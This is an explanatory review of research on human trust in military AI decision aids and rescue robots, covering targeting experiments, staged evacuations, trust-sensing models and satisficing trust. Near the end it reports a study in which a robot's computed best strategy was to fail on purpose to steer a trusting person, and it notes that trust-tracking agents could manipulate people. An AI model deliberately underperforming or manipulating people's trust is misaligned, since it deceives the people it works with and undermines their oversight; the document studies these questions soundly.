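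In an Australian experiment, advice had no detectable effect. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone approached friendly soldiers. The trainee controlled a gunsight with a mouse and was supposed to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software. Trainees knew the labels could be wrong.

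Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often trainees made the right decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues give a fuller account of the experiment in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. They at first suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so after showing sharp film to 54 trainees, they darkened and blurred it for the other 27. The labels still had no significant effect, although 27 people are too few to rule out a moderate one.

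The trainees needed help identifying the camera, which had an unusual shape and which many took for a weapon. When the labels were incorrect, the researchers' model puts the chance of a correct decision about a stranger in military clothing at 94% if he carried a rifle and 32% if he carried the camera. In the blurred film, the figures were 87% and 20%. Correct labels did not detectably improve the trainees' decisions. Trusting their own eyes protected the trainees from wrong labels, but it may also have led to the deaths of some photographers in the simulation.

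Dobos and colleagues suggest that the warning about wrong labels made trainees disregard all of them. That can't fully explain it, because Holbrook's robot also warned people that it could be wrong, and they followed it anyway. The two kinds of advice were about equally worthless, since labels in the Australian clips were as likely to be wrong as right. The clearest difference is that the trainees could see, or thought they could see, the object for themselves.

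In all three experiments with random or deliberately mixed advice, ignoring the agent was a good policy. A real system that was right only half the time would not be worth using, so we can learn little from these experiments about how much people lose by ignoring a good one. The rescue simulation by Oveisi and Manjunatha has the opposite limitation, because its language model gave useful directions and the researchers had not yet tested incorrect advice.

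Their finding that experts kept checking the advice while novices followed it passively is based on where people looked. When the model was available, the share of viewing time that novices spent on the map appears to have fallen by about 18 percentage points, compared with about seven for experts. But players also have to look at the map to move, so looking at it isn't necessarily checking the advice. Following the directions without checking would do harm only if the model sent a novice towards a fire or a victim who was already dead.

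Checking a language model's output can also be inherently harder than checking a classifier's. The Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* notes that people can, at least in principle, verify whether a classifier has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, but that generative AI used for intelligence analysis and planning poses a different challenge. A commander can't check a plan by looking again at a single object, as a soldier can with a vehicle, and may not learn whether a rejected plan would have worked better.

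### An AI or a human analyst?

Whether people seem too trusting of AI also depends on the comparison researchers use. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers with the truth, while Kahn compared how people responded to the same kind of advice from an AI and from a person. Kahn's cadets switched after 6.5% of AI recommendations and 6.1% of human ones. In the matched public sample, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. The difference between AI and human advice was not significant in either group.

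*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants favoured target intelligence from human analysts over intelligence from AI. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system that helps choose military targets, and the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* explains that the design compares the two sources in simulated decisions.

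Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from one study.

The greater reluctance at high collateral damage could be a feeling that machines shouldn't make such decisions. But a simple threshold produces the same pattern. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts identify the right person 95% of the time and the AI 85%. Give the military value of hitting the right target 100 points. Leaving aside the wrong of killing a misidentified person and much of what the law requires, a strike is worth considering only if

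chance of a correct identification × 100 > harm to bystanders.

Both the AI and the human analysts pass the test if the harm is 30 points, but only the analysts pass if it is 90. The officer's trust in each source is the same in both cases, yet the gap in approvals appears only when the stakes are high. Whether this counts as algorithm aversion depends on whether the officer is right to think the AI is less accurate.

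Officers may also prefer intelligence from humans and still trust AI too much. Suppose they approve 80% of the strikes that human analysts recommend and 70% of those the AI recommends, when only half of each set is justified. They would trust the AI less than the analysts but still approve too many of its strikes. To test for overtrust, researchers would need cases with a known right answer, which is easier to establish for a picture of an aeroplane than for a decision that weighs a strike's military value against civilian lives.

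Explanations reduced the aversion. Shereshevsky reports that the gap between intelligence from AI and intelligence from humans disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This makes sense if the details gave officers something to check. Someone who learns what evidence a system used to mark a man as a militant can ask whether another person might fit that evidence just as well, instead of having to trust the system.

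But details can persuade people without informing them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI. A useful explanation should raise approval of well-founded strikes and lower approval of badly founded ones. Closing the gap with human analysts doesn't show that an explanation does this, because officers might have become more willing to approve both kinds of strike.

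### Rapid approvals in war

Reports from real wars seem to contradict the finding of aversion. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* reports that +972 Magazine found the Israeli military had used AI to select more than 30,000 targets in Gaza with minimal human input. Personnel reportedly disregarded a false positive rate of 10%. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,000 people would have been on it by mistake. A reader of Schneier's blog noted that *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that operators approved suggestions from the system, called Lavender, in as little as 20 seconds.

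Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They interpret later reporting as showing that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders would accept under Israel's rules of engagement. But even if the reports of 20-second approvals are accurate, they don't show that the operators trusted the AI too much. An operator might doubt a recommendation and still approve it because a commander has decided that the system's error rate is acceptable. Kahn and colleagues also make this distinction, and would attribute the resulting mistakes to the organisation rather than to the operator's automation bias.

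The number of targets also affects how carefully people can check each one. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. One reviewer working an eight-hour shift without breaks would have less than ten minutes for each of the 50. An officer who examines a single strike carefully in an experiment might have no time to do so at work. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that, in the war against Iran, the US military used its Maven Smart System to bring information to senior commanders in minutes, a process that used to take hours or days. That speed reduces the time available for checking, though it doesn't prove that anyone stopped.

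Experiments on individual judgement and reports from war can both be right, because a person can be reluctant to rely on an AI when considering one case while their organisation approves its recommendations in bulk. Experiments would better match the reported conditions if participants had a long queue of targets, little time and a commander who had already endorsed the system.

### Advice to fire and advice to hold fire

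People may also respond differently to the same agent depending on what it recommends. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants were less willing to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round. The experimenters had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths, so the two errors were meant to be similarly serious, but participants still seemed reluctant to kill on the robot's advice. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might be less susceptible to bad advice to do harm than to bad advice to avoid it.

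The Australian trainees showed no such restraint, although Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude in the official account of the experiment that the trainees hesitated to pull the trigger. They base this on decisions made with clear footage, of which 96.1% were correct when holding fire was right and 68.9% when shooting was right. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the number of people the trainees shot for carrying a camera. The two figures also don't match the overall accuracy of 77.6%. About half of the clips showed a weapon, so overall accuracy should be close to the average of the two, which is 82.5%.

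The numbers fit if 96.1% is instead the share of decisions to hold fire that were correct, and 68.9% the share of decisions to shoot. If *s* is the share of clips in which trainees fired, then

0.689*s* + 0.961(1 − *s*) = 0.776,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.68. On this reading, trainees fired in about two-thirds of the clips, when only about half called for it. The most useful thing the labels could have done was to stop them from shooting, and the labels did not detectably do so.

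Holbrook's participants were deciding whether to bomb a building from the air, and nobody was about to attack them. The trainees, by contrast, had orders to protect colleagues visible on the screen, and a missed gunman might have killed one of them within seconds. A low threshold for shooting makes more sense in the trainees' position, even though the rules of engagement did not allow it. With that threshold, a label reading "camera" had to be very credible to change the decision, just as an all-clear does when an ambush is 50 times as bad as a delay.

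A single rate of reliance is therefore weak evidence of whether people trust an agent too much. In the mountain patrol, for example, players' willingness to follow a warning didn't show whether they would have accepted another all-clear. Researchers need to measure reliance separately for right and wrong advice, and for advice to act and advice to hold back.

Researchers also need to test whether people miss threats when the agent gives no alert. Kahn and colleagues could not measure this kind of error, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to change their answer. Holbrook's robot commented on every photograph, so it was never silent. A soldier who has come to depend on a scout's warnings may stop looking out for enemies while the scout is silent, and on a patrol that could be the most harmful form of automation bias.

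## Do questionnaires and simulated danger show how people would act?

A rescue service that wants to know whether its crews will follow a new robot can usually consult questionnaire ratings and choices made in simulations. Both may be misleading, because people sometimes follow a machine they say they distrust, and they may act differently in a burning building than in front of a screen.

### Following a robot without trusting it

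*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) compared what people said about a robot with whether they used it. Online participants had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to use a guide robot. The robot followed a preset route that led straight to the exit, wandered for 90 seconds before reaching it, or ended in a corner with no exit in sight. Participants didn't know that the robot's performance would be the same in both mazes.

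In the first experiment, 106 people played for a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds. Of the 60 who had followed a bad robot through the first maze, 42 chose it again for the second, although only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it. Twenty people used the robot without reporting trust, and 12 of them said they did so out of curiosity.

The second experiment had 129 participants and no bonus. Participants had 60 seconds to escape, shown on a countdown, and were told to act as they would in a real emergency. Reported trust in a bad robot fell by 53%, as it had in the first experiment, but this time about half of the participants stopped using it. In the second maze, the correlation between using the robot and reporting trust in it was 0.42 with the bonus and 0.75 in the emergency.

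Robinette and colleagues conclude that small cash bonuses may be a poor substitute for danger. They are probably right, but the emergency version also had a different robot, a shorter time limit and different instructions. The survey asked people after their choice whether they had trusted the robot when they made it, so they may have given answers that fit the decision. Many participants also still treated the emergency as a game. Of the 31 people who returned to a bad robot, 13 mentioned curiosity, which is an unlikely motive in a real fire.

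People can also rely more on something they trust less because it is convenient. In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because they faced fewer social barriers to using it. Habit may also lead people to rely on something without trusting it more. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) point out that a driver can get used to a red warning light without ever deciding that the car is safe.

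### The case for and against simulation

Simulation lets researchers stage failures they could not ethically cause in real life. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine spending four weeks on safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day, they chose between an excursion and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly until the fourth week, then failed three days in a row, and the cat died if they did not check. Trust rose quickly while the robot worked, and people checked less and less often.

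Nobody could run that experiment with real cats. The simulation also gave everyone the same failure on the same days and recorded every choice. Field data are rarely so complete. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) notes that records of real decisions show whether judges and doctors relied on a machine, but not how long they spent on its explanation or how they compared its confidence with their own.

The main argument against simulation is that participants know they can't be hurt. Most missions also last only minutes, which is too short for people to develop the boredom and bad habits of a long deployment. The safari was set over four weeks, but participants only imagined that time passing.

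Many participants are students, who have seldom seen a rescue robot fail, whereas mine rescuers have seen it happen or know people who have. During the 2006 Sago Mine disaster in the United States, a robot's tether became tangled and the robot lost power within the first 40 feet. In *Underground mine rescue robotic systems*, one participant wanted to see a robot's trials before trusting it, and another said even a 1% failure rate was unacceptable. Such people may start with much less trust than a student who has just met a friendly robot in a laboratory. Their trust isn't necessarily better calibrated, because a robot that fails 1% of the time may still be well worth following.

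### A smoke alarm in a real building

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tried to make people feel they were in danger. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the researchers recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them what the study was about. A robot with "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

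While the volunteer was reading behind a closed door, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red and pointing its white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected that group to ignore it. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure.

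The other volunteers took part in small exploratory studies with different failures. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reports that two of the six participants squeezed past the furniture, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again. A questionnaire given then would have recorded their distrust, but not that four of them had stayed in the building when the alarm sounded.

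The result is striking, but it doesn't show that earlier errors have no effect. If one person in five would refuse to follow a robot that had got lost, the chance that 13 such people in a row would all follow it is still

0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%.

Following the robot in the main experiment was also not clearly a mistake. The back exit was real, there was smoke in the corridor to the familiar exit, and a robot that had failed to find a conference room might still be able to guide people to a fire exit. The test in which the robot directed people to a dark room is better evidence of overtrust, but only six people took part in it.

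The volunteers may also not have been afraid. Alan Wagner, a member of the team, explains in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) why a believable emergency is hard to stage. People know they are in an experiment, an ethics board has to approve the deception, and a convincing emergency could make someone panic and get hurt. On a campus, word also spreads that the fire is fake, so researchers have to finish within a few days.

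People obeyed a robot at nearly the same rate in a later experiment that Wagner also worked on. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with 112 people, some alone and others in groups. About 95% followed a robot towards a distant, less familiar exit.

People obeyed robots much less in a virtual version. Wagner describes a robot that guided online participants to a meeting room, with or without making mistakes, before an emergency began. In one arrangement, the robot then led people all the way to the exit. In the other, robots stood at successive points and directed people from one to the next. The table shows how many followed.

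| Situation in the virtual building | Robot leads | Robots point the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

In a real building, a robot that had earlier made a mistake pointed the way in a smoky corridor with no crowd present, and all 13 people followed it. In the most similar virtual test, 19% did. A rescue service that had seen only the virtual result would have worried that people would not follow its robots. After the real experiment, Wagner said that the more important question might be how to stop people from trusting robots too much.

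Fear may explain part of the difference. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that people in danger may be glad to share responsibility with a robot. But in the maze experiment, only 70% of the people who imagined an emergency chose the robot for the first maze, compared with 85% of those playing for a bonus. Many of those imagining an emergency said they did not want to put their lives in the hands of a machine. They had time to think about that before the clock started, unlike someone who opens a door and finds smoke. The virtual and physical experiments also differed in their participants and in whether a robot was physically present, so no one can say how much of the gap is due to danger.

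Simulations can still accurately show whether people understand a robot's directions. When Wagner's group tested this, they found little difference between virtual, filmed and physically present robots. Whether people obey the directions seems to depend more on the setting. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes a compromise, in which people experience the emergency through a headset. This should feel more threatening than a laptop game, but researchers would still need to check the results against behaviour in a real building.

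### Soldiers, real vehicles and live ammunition

Field exercises use trained people and real equipment instead of staged danger. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes live-fire gunnery at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Of the twelve soldiers, all from one platoon, eight operated armed robotic vehicles from inside modified armoured vehicles, in crews of one operator and one gunner. The other four ran the armoured vehicles. The robotic vehicles could drive autonomously, but only slowly, for safety.

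Army evaluators scored four crews on seven engagements each, with 70 out of 100 needed to qualify. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. The least experienced crew, which was slow to find and hit its targets, had four of the five failures.

The soldiers did not trust the vehicles much. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.6 and their autonomous capability at 1.4, while gunners rated them at 3.5 and 2.0. Brewer and colleagues found that soldiers did many tasks by hand even after substantial training. Low trust and low reliance went together here, and good scores are not evidence that the crews trusted the autonomy. The equipment was at an early stage of development and had technical faults, so the soldiers' caution may have been well calibrated.

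Gunners rated the autonomous driving poorly although they never used it. Brewer and colleagues suspect that the gunners picked up this opinion from the operators, which would fit the view that trust spreads through a team.

The researchers also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs, hoping to learn about trust from the crew's talk rather than from another questionnaire. Words such as "look" and "heard" usually made up 6% to 8% of the talk, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. With four runs, the difference could easily be chance. It could also mean only that crews who see more targets talk more about seeing them, which has little to do with trust in a vehicle.

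The exercise was closer to real operations than any of the games, but the targets didn't shoot back. It also had no comparison group with different vehicles or training, so researchers could observe that trust was low but couldn't isolate the cause.

### Estimating trust from clicks, skin and brain waves

Soldiers can't fill in a questionnaire under fire, so researchers try to infer trust from signals that people give off while they work. They do this partly in the hope that an agent could one day respond to those signals.

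In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people worked with a simulated system that searched satellite data for troop movements. The system was right 67% or 84% of the time, depending on the session. Participants could accept its results or open the images and check. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and they used a slider to rate how much they agreed that they trusted the system. This produced 2,304 ratings over four sessions on different days.

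Meanwhile, sensors recorded heartbeat, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and the brain's electrical activity and blood oxygen. The software logged behaviour, such as how often people checked a verdict and how long they spent on it. The researchers built a linear model to predict the slider rating from about 680 candidate measurements, including personality and background. The model typically used about 320 of them.

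They tested the model on missions they had held back. Its accuracy, called Q², averaged 0.64, where

Q² = 1 − (squared error of the model / squared error of always guessing the average).

The model's typical error was 0.13 on a slider from 0 to 1. Guessing the average every time would have given an estimated error of about 0.21.

That is a real improvement, but some of it may come from differences between people rather than changes in their trust. Some participants always gave high ratings and others always gave low ones, and the training data included five other missions from the same person on the same day. If stable differences between people accounted for half of the variation in ratings, a model that used only each person's average would reach a Q² of 0.5 without any sensors. Comparing the two models would show how much the sensors add. Rindfuss and colleagues report that predictions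 got worse when they left a person out of the training data entirely. A commander would most want to hear about people whose trust swung sharply, and the model also did less well with them.

In *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025) used only brain activity to infer trust, recorded with 62 scalp electrodes (EEG). Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed coloured cubes on a rack in a space station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30%. The students moved a trust slider whenever they liked, between 66 and 281 times in about an hour.

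The researchers compared two ways of predicting the slider. One used the strength of the signals in each brain region. The other measured how closely signals from different places were synchronised, and treated electrodes with synchronised signals as a network. Networks over the front and centre of the head gave smaller errors than signal strength for all ten students, although for some the improvement was tiny.

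Bales and colleagues built a separate model for each student, so a new person would first have to provide ratings. They tested each model on moments drawn at random from the same hour of recording, which is easier than predicting trust on another day. The models were least accurate for the students who moved the slider most often and furthest.

In both experiments, trust changed largely because participants saw the machine make mistakes. A sensor might therefore detect surprise, or the effort of checking the machine, rather than trust. A useful control would be to surprise participants with something unrelated to the machine, such as a sudden noise, and see whether the model classifies their response as a loss of trust.

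The more basic problem is that both models learned to predict what people *say*. If a person rates an agent at 3 out of 7 and follows it anyway, a perfect model will return a 3. Suppose a model's predictions correlate at 0.8 with ratings (roughly what a Q² of 0.64 implies), and ratings correlate at 0.42 with use of the robot, as they did in the bonus maze. If the model knows nothing about use beyond what the ratings contain, its correlation with use will be only

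0.8 × 0.42 ≈ 0.34.

Squaring this correlation shows that it would explain about 11% of the variation in what people do. Models that include clicks could do better, because checking a verdict is itself behaviour. But then researchers might as well train those models to predict the next decision directly.

### What a better test would look like

Wagner recommends testing many factors in simulation, then testing the most promising ones in a few realistic experiments. For a search robot, those experiments could take place at a fire service's training ground, with crews who already work together and a robot that runs on its own software.

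A study with a realistic error rate would need many missions. A robot that gives 20 pieces of advice per mission and is wrong 2% of the time makes an error every two and a half missions on average, so ten errors would take about 25 missions. Researchers could speed this up by staging a few extra faults of the kinds the robot already has. The crews would also work with the robot on days when nothing goes wrong, which is when people stop checking its advice.

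Bad decisions should have consequences short of injury. Following wrong advice could leave a dummy casualty behind or count against the crew's qualification, as a missed target did at Fort Carson. For each piece of advice, observers would record whether it was right and whether the crew followed it, checked it or ignored it. On a random half of the missions, crew members would also rate their trust in the robot and in each other. Comparing the two halves would show whether being asked about trust changes how people behave.

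Similar crews should run the same missions in virtual reality. If, for example, crews in headsets follow 40% of the wrong advice and crews on the training ground follow 70%, researchers will know that the simulation understates how often people follow wrong advice, by 30 percentage points. Developers of trust sensors could train them on data from some of the crews and test how well they predict the next decision in the others.

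Researchers can't have a faulty robot lead a crew into a real fire as an experiment. But fire services could log the advice their existing robots give on real call-outs, and researchers could then check whether crews follow or reject it as often as they did in training.

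## Should an agent restore trust, or keep it at the level the task needs?

Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that trust should match a robot's skills, because misplaced trust can put people in danger. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise sets appropriate reliance as the goal, rather than maximum acceptance. Trust-repair researchers, however, usually count a rise in trust after an apology or explanation as a success. By that measure, a repair succeeds even if the robot persuades a crew to trust its faulty sensor again.

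Measures of trust repair and trust calibration agree when a capable robot has had one unlucky failure. If the failure revealed a real weakness, an apology that restores trust would count as a successful repair but would do harm by leaving the crew trusting the robot too much. Good calibration isn't always enough either, since a crew can know exactly how good its robot is and still find that it isn't good enough for the next task.

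### Trust that is good enough

*Steps Towards Satisficing Distributed Dynamic Team Trust* (Hunt, Baber and colleagues, 2023) proposes that teams aim for "satisficing" trust, a term from economics for settling for an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Webb and Hunt turned the idea into a procedure for human-robot teams. They point out that the trust a team needs can change during a mission even if nobody makes a mistake.

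Before the mission, team members answer a short survey about their trust in the robot and get the kind of briefing described earlier. They also agree on how much the robot may decide in each set of conditions, what will trigger a change, and who is responsible for what.

During the mission, software would estimate trust without interrupting anyone. Webb and Hunt rule out pop-up questionnaires and suggest signals such as how often people intervene, how quickly they decide and who communicates with whom. In the Bristol search for gas leaks, changes in participants' trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain evidence into probabilities, would turn such signals into estimates of trust. Each robot would also estimate how much it should trust its teammates, and might monitor someone more closely after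 they broke a regulation.

The software then compares its estimate of trust with the level the next task requires. If trust is too low, the robot can try to repair or build it. If the robot's abilities no longer suit the task, it can dampen trust by warning people about its limits. The team can also give people more control, so that the task requires less trust. After the mission, the team checks the trust estimates against what people did and simulates what would have happened if the robot had responded differently.

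The procedure is still an outline, and the evidence so far concerns single parts of it, such as the movement measure.

### Mapping a corridor and choosing whom to rescue

An example with invented numbers shows how the same robot can be trusted enough for one task and not for another. Let *p* be the crew's estimate of the probability that the robot will do a task correctly. Letting it act alone saves *B* minutes if it is right and costs *C* minutes if it is wrong. This is worthwhile if *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or

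*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose the crew puts *p* at 0.80. A correct corridor map from the robot would save the crew 10 minutes, and a faulty one would lose them 15. The required trust is 15/25, or 0.60, which is below *p*, so the robot can go ahead.

The robot then finds two trapped people and can free only one before the ceiling falls. Letting it choose would save two minutes over asking the crew. Even if the crew treated a wrong choice as no worse than losing 98 minutes, which is far too little for a life, the required trust would be 98/100, or 0.98.

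Raising trust that far is unrealistic. If the crew's trust of 0.80 reflects eight successes and two failures, the robot would need 90 correct decisions in a row to raise it to 0.98 (98/100). An apology for the two failures might raise a questionnaire score, but it wouldn't add any successes.

The crew can instead lower the trust the task needs by having the robot report where the two people are and what condition they seem to be in, and letting a firefighter choose. Suppose the report saves two minutes of searching, and a mistake wastes three because the firefighter can check the report on the robot's camera. The required trust is now 3/5, or 0.60, so the crew's 0.80 is enough, although neither the robot nor the crew's trust in it has changed.

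Later, smoke cuts the robot's mapping accuracy to 50%, but the crew still believes it is 80%. The robot should warn them, and someone should take over the mapping. A sensible response therefore depends on both what the robot can do and how much the crew trusts it.

| Is the robot good enough for the task? | Does the crew trust it enough? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Carry on. |
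| Yes | No | Show evidence of its ability, or give people more control if there is no time. |
| No | Yes | Warn the crew and give people more control. |
| No | No | Give people more control and don't try to raise trust. |

Satisficing also differs from strict calibration. If the robot mapped 95% of corridors correctly, the crew's trust of 0.80 would be undertrust, and a strict calibrator would try to raise it. A satisficer would leave it alone, because mapping needs trust of only 0.60 and raising it further would distract the crew from other work.

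### Why people keep the value judgements

Giving people more control requires variable autonomy, meaning the robot's freedom to act can go up or down during a mission. Webb and Hunt would let a slow rover map an empty building by itself, but would reduce the autonomy of an unreliable drone flying near civilians. They would want a robot to pass the decision to a person if it had to choose between watching a target building and helping a civilian leave.

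Webb and Hunt do not think accuracy is enough for a robot to choose whom to rescue, although the formula for required trust suggests it could be. They argue that the choice depends on what matters most, and that a long record of correct maps is no evidence about that. Laws and regulations settle some cases, but people have to fill the gaps with their own values. Hunt and colleagues doubt that teams can align robots with such values at all, as opposed to goals and legal principles. They give the example of defusing a bomb to save many people at the cost of one life.

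Accountability is another reason. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, argue that people must answer for what robots do because robots have no legal standing. In their design, the robot makes ordinary decisions and hands morally sensitive ones to the operator, who can overrule it at any time. Designers would first ask people which features make a situation morally sensitive, such as the number of victims or the risk of collapse.

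An exhausted firefighter won't necessarily choose better than a machine. A fire service could make the value judgement in advance by agreeing on a rule for whom to rescue first and having the robot apply it. People would still make the judgement, with more time to think, but the rule would fail in situations nobody foresaw.

A more serious difficulty is that the robot has to recognise a moral decision before it can hand it over. Verhagen and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of their design. If the robot recognised 90% of moral decisions and the operator noticed half of the rest, the robot would make 5% of them without anyone intervening. If the operator were overloaded and noticed only one in five, the share would rise to 8%. Their study was a focus group with five experts about how to measure human control, so it doesn't show how often such misses would happen.

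### A robot that gives up authority

*Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis, tested whether giving up authority could repair trust. Thirty people from the author's social network played a simulated rescue mission with two rule-based agents. RescueBot explored by itself, while the participant controlled HelperBot. After about four minutes, RescueBot sent HelperBot to a job without asking.

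RescueBot then promised half of the participants that it would do better. It made a promise to the other half too, but also gave up some authority. It had previously announced "I will remove the stones", but now it recommended removing them and waited for the participant to decide. These 15 participants also got a button to stop RescueBot from working with HelperBot, and nine of them used it.

| Trust score (apparently out of 100) | Promise only | Promise and less authority |
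|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| After the violation | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| At the end | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Neither response restored trust. After the promise alone, trust fell by another 1.4 points. When RescueBot also gave up authority, trust fell by 6.6 points based on the averages in the table, though the thesis reports an average change of 5.9. The difference between the two groups was not significant. Using the smaller figure, and with 15 people per group, the results are compatible with trust changing anywhere from 13 points less favorably to four points more favorably when RescueBot gave up authority than after the promise alone.

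The experiment had other problems. The violation made little impression on some participants, one of whom said that the robots had only followed orders. The simulation also slowed from about a tenth of a second per step at the start to over a second by the end, which may have lowered the final scores in both groups. Kroon suggests that the additional decisions overloaded people and harmed the recovery of trust. But among participants whose robot gave up authority, those who reported a heavier workload tended to regain more trust.

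The thesis also judged the robot's loss of authority by whether trust rose, as repair research does. On the satisficing view, reducing a robot's authority should let a team work well with the trust it already has. To test that claim, a study would compare how many victims the teams rescued and how many bad decisions they prevented, even if trust stayed at 55.

### Productive teams with little trust

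*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* seems to show that such teams are possible, but it simulates people as simple programs whose trust goes up and down according to fixed rules, so it is not evidence about how real people behave. In each of 50 runs per scenario, five simulated people worked with five simulated robots for the equivalent of about 33 hours. The table gives three of the five scenarios, with trust on a scale from 0 to 100 and productivity in tasks per 1,000 units of working time.

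| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Tasks that succeeded | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 63.8% | 4.29 |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 50.8% | 3.28 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33.4% | 2.15 |

The least trusting scenario was the most productive, and the simulated people trusted the unreliable robots most, largely because the researcher set initial trust at 20 for the reliable robots and 70 for the unreliable ones. Trust in the reliable robots then rose by 18 points, compared with three for the unreliable ones, so the simulated people were learning in the right direction, but the simulation ended before the gap closed.

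It is still odd that trust in robots that failed most of the time rose at all. Part of the reason may be that messages from the robots also increase trust in this model. The model reproduced the strength of only four of eight relationships from a large review of real experiments.

The paper's own analysis suggests that the low-trust team did well because its robots were reliable, and that trust had little to do with it. When the researcher varied one factor at a time, reliability accounted for 89% of the variation in productivity, and transparency for 3%. The paper instead suggests that the team did well because its robots were transparent, so people could check the robots' work. Real people who distrusted a robot this much might switch it off.

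### What if the estimate is wrong?

A system that manages trust has to measure it, but the signals are ambiguous. Someone who rarely intervenes may trust the robot or may be too busy to look at it. Even the model that used heartbeat, brain activity and clicks was typically off by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Webb and Hunt accept that such measures still need stronger evidence.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the crew's trust and the level the task requires. An error of 0.13 is harmless when trust is 0.80 and the task requires 0.98, but it could easily change the decision if the task requires 0.75. In close cases, the team can keep a person in control until it knows more.

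The most important decision, whether people should take control from the robot, may not require an estimate of their trust. If the robot isn't good enough for a task, people should take control whether they trust it or not. The estimate is useful mainly for deciding whether the robot should also warn or reassure them. A fire service could therefore adopt variable autonomy now, based on test results for its robots, and add trust estimates later if they prove accurate enough.

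### Managing trust without manipulating people

An agent that tracks people's trust could use what it learns to manipulate them. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that helped people clear a table. The robot estimated their trust and moved three plastic bottles before attempting a wine glass. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people stopped it from taking the glass 31% less often than they stopped a robot that began with the glass. With a real robot and 20 participants, they stopped it 71% less often.

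This worked out well because the robot never dropped anything, but carrying a plastic bottle is weak evidence that a robot can carry a wine glass. Chen and colleagues then calculated the best strategy for a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten. With a trusting person, it was to fail with the bottles on purpose so that the person would take the glass. This strategy scored better in simulation than one that maximised trust (−1.36 against −1.65), but Chen and colleagues did not test it with real people.

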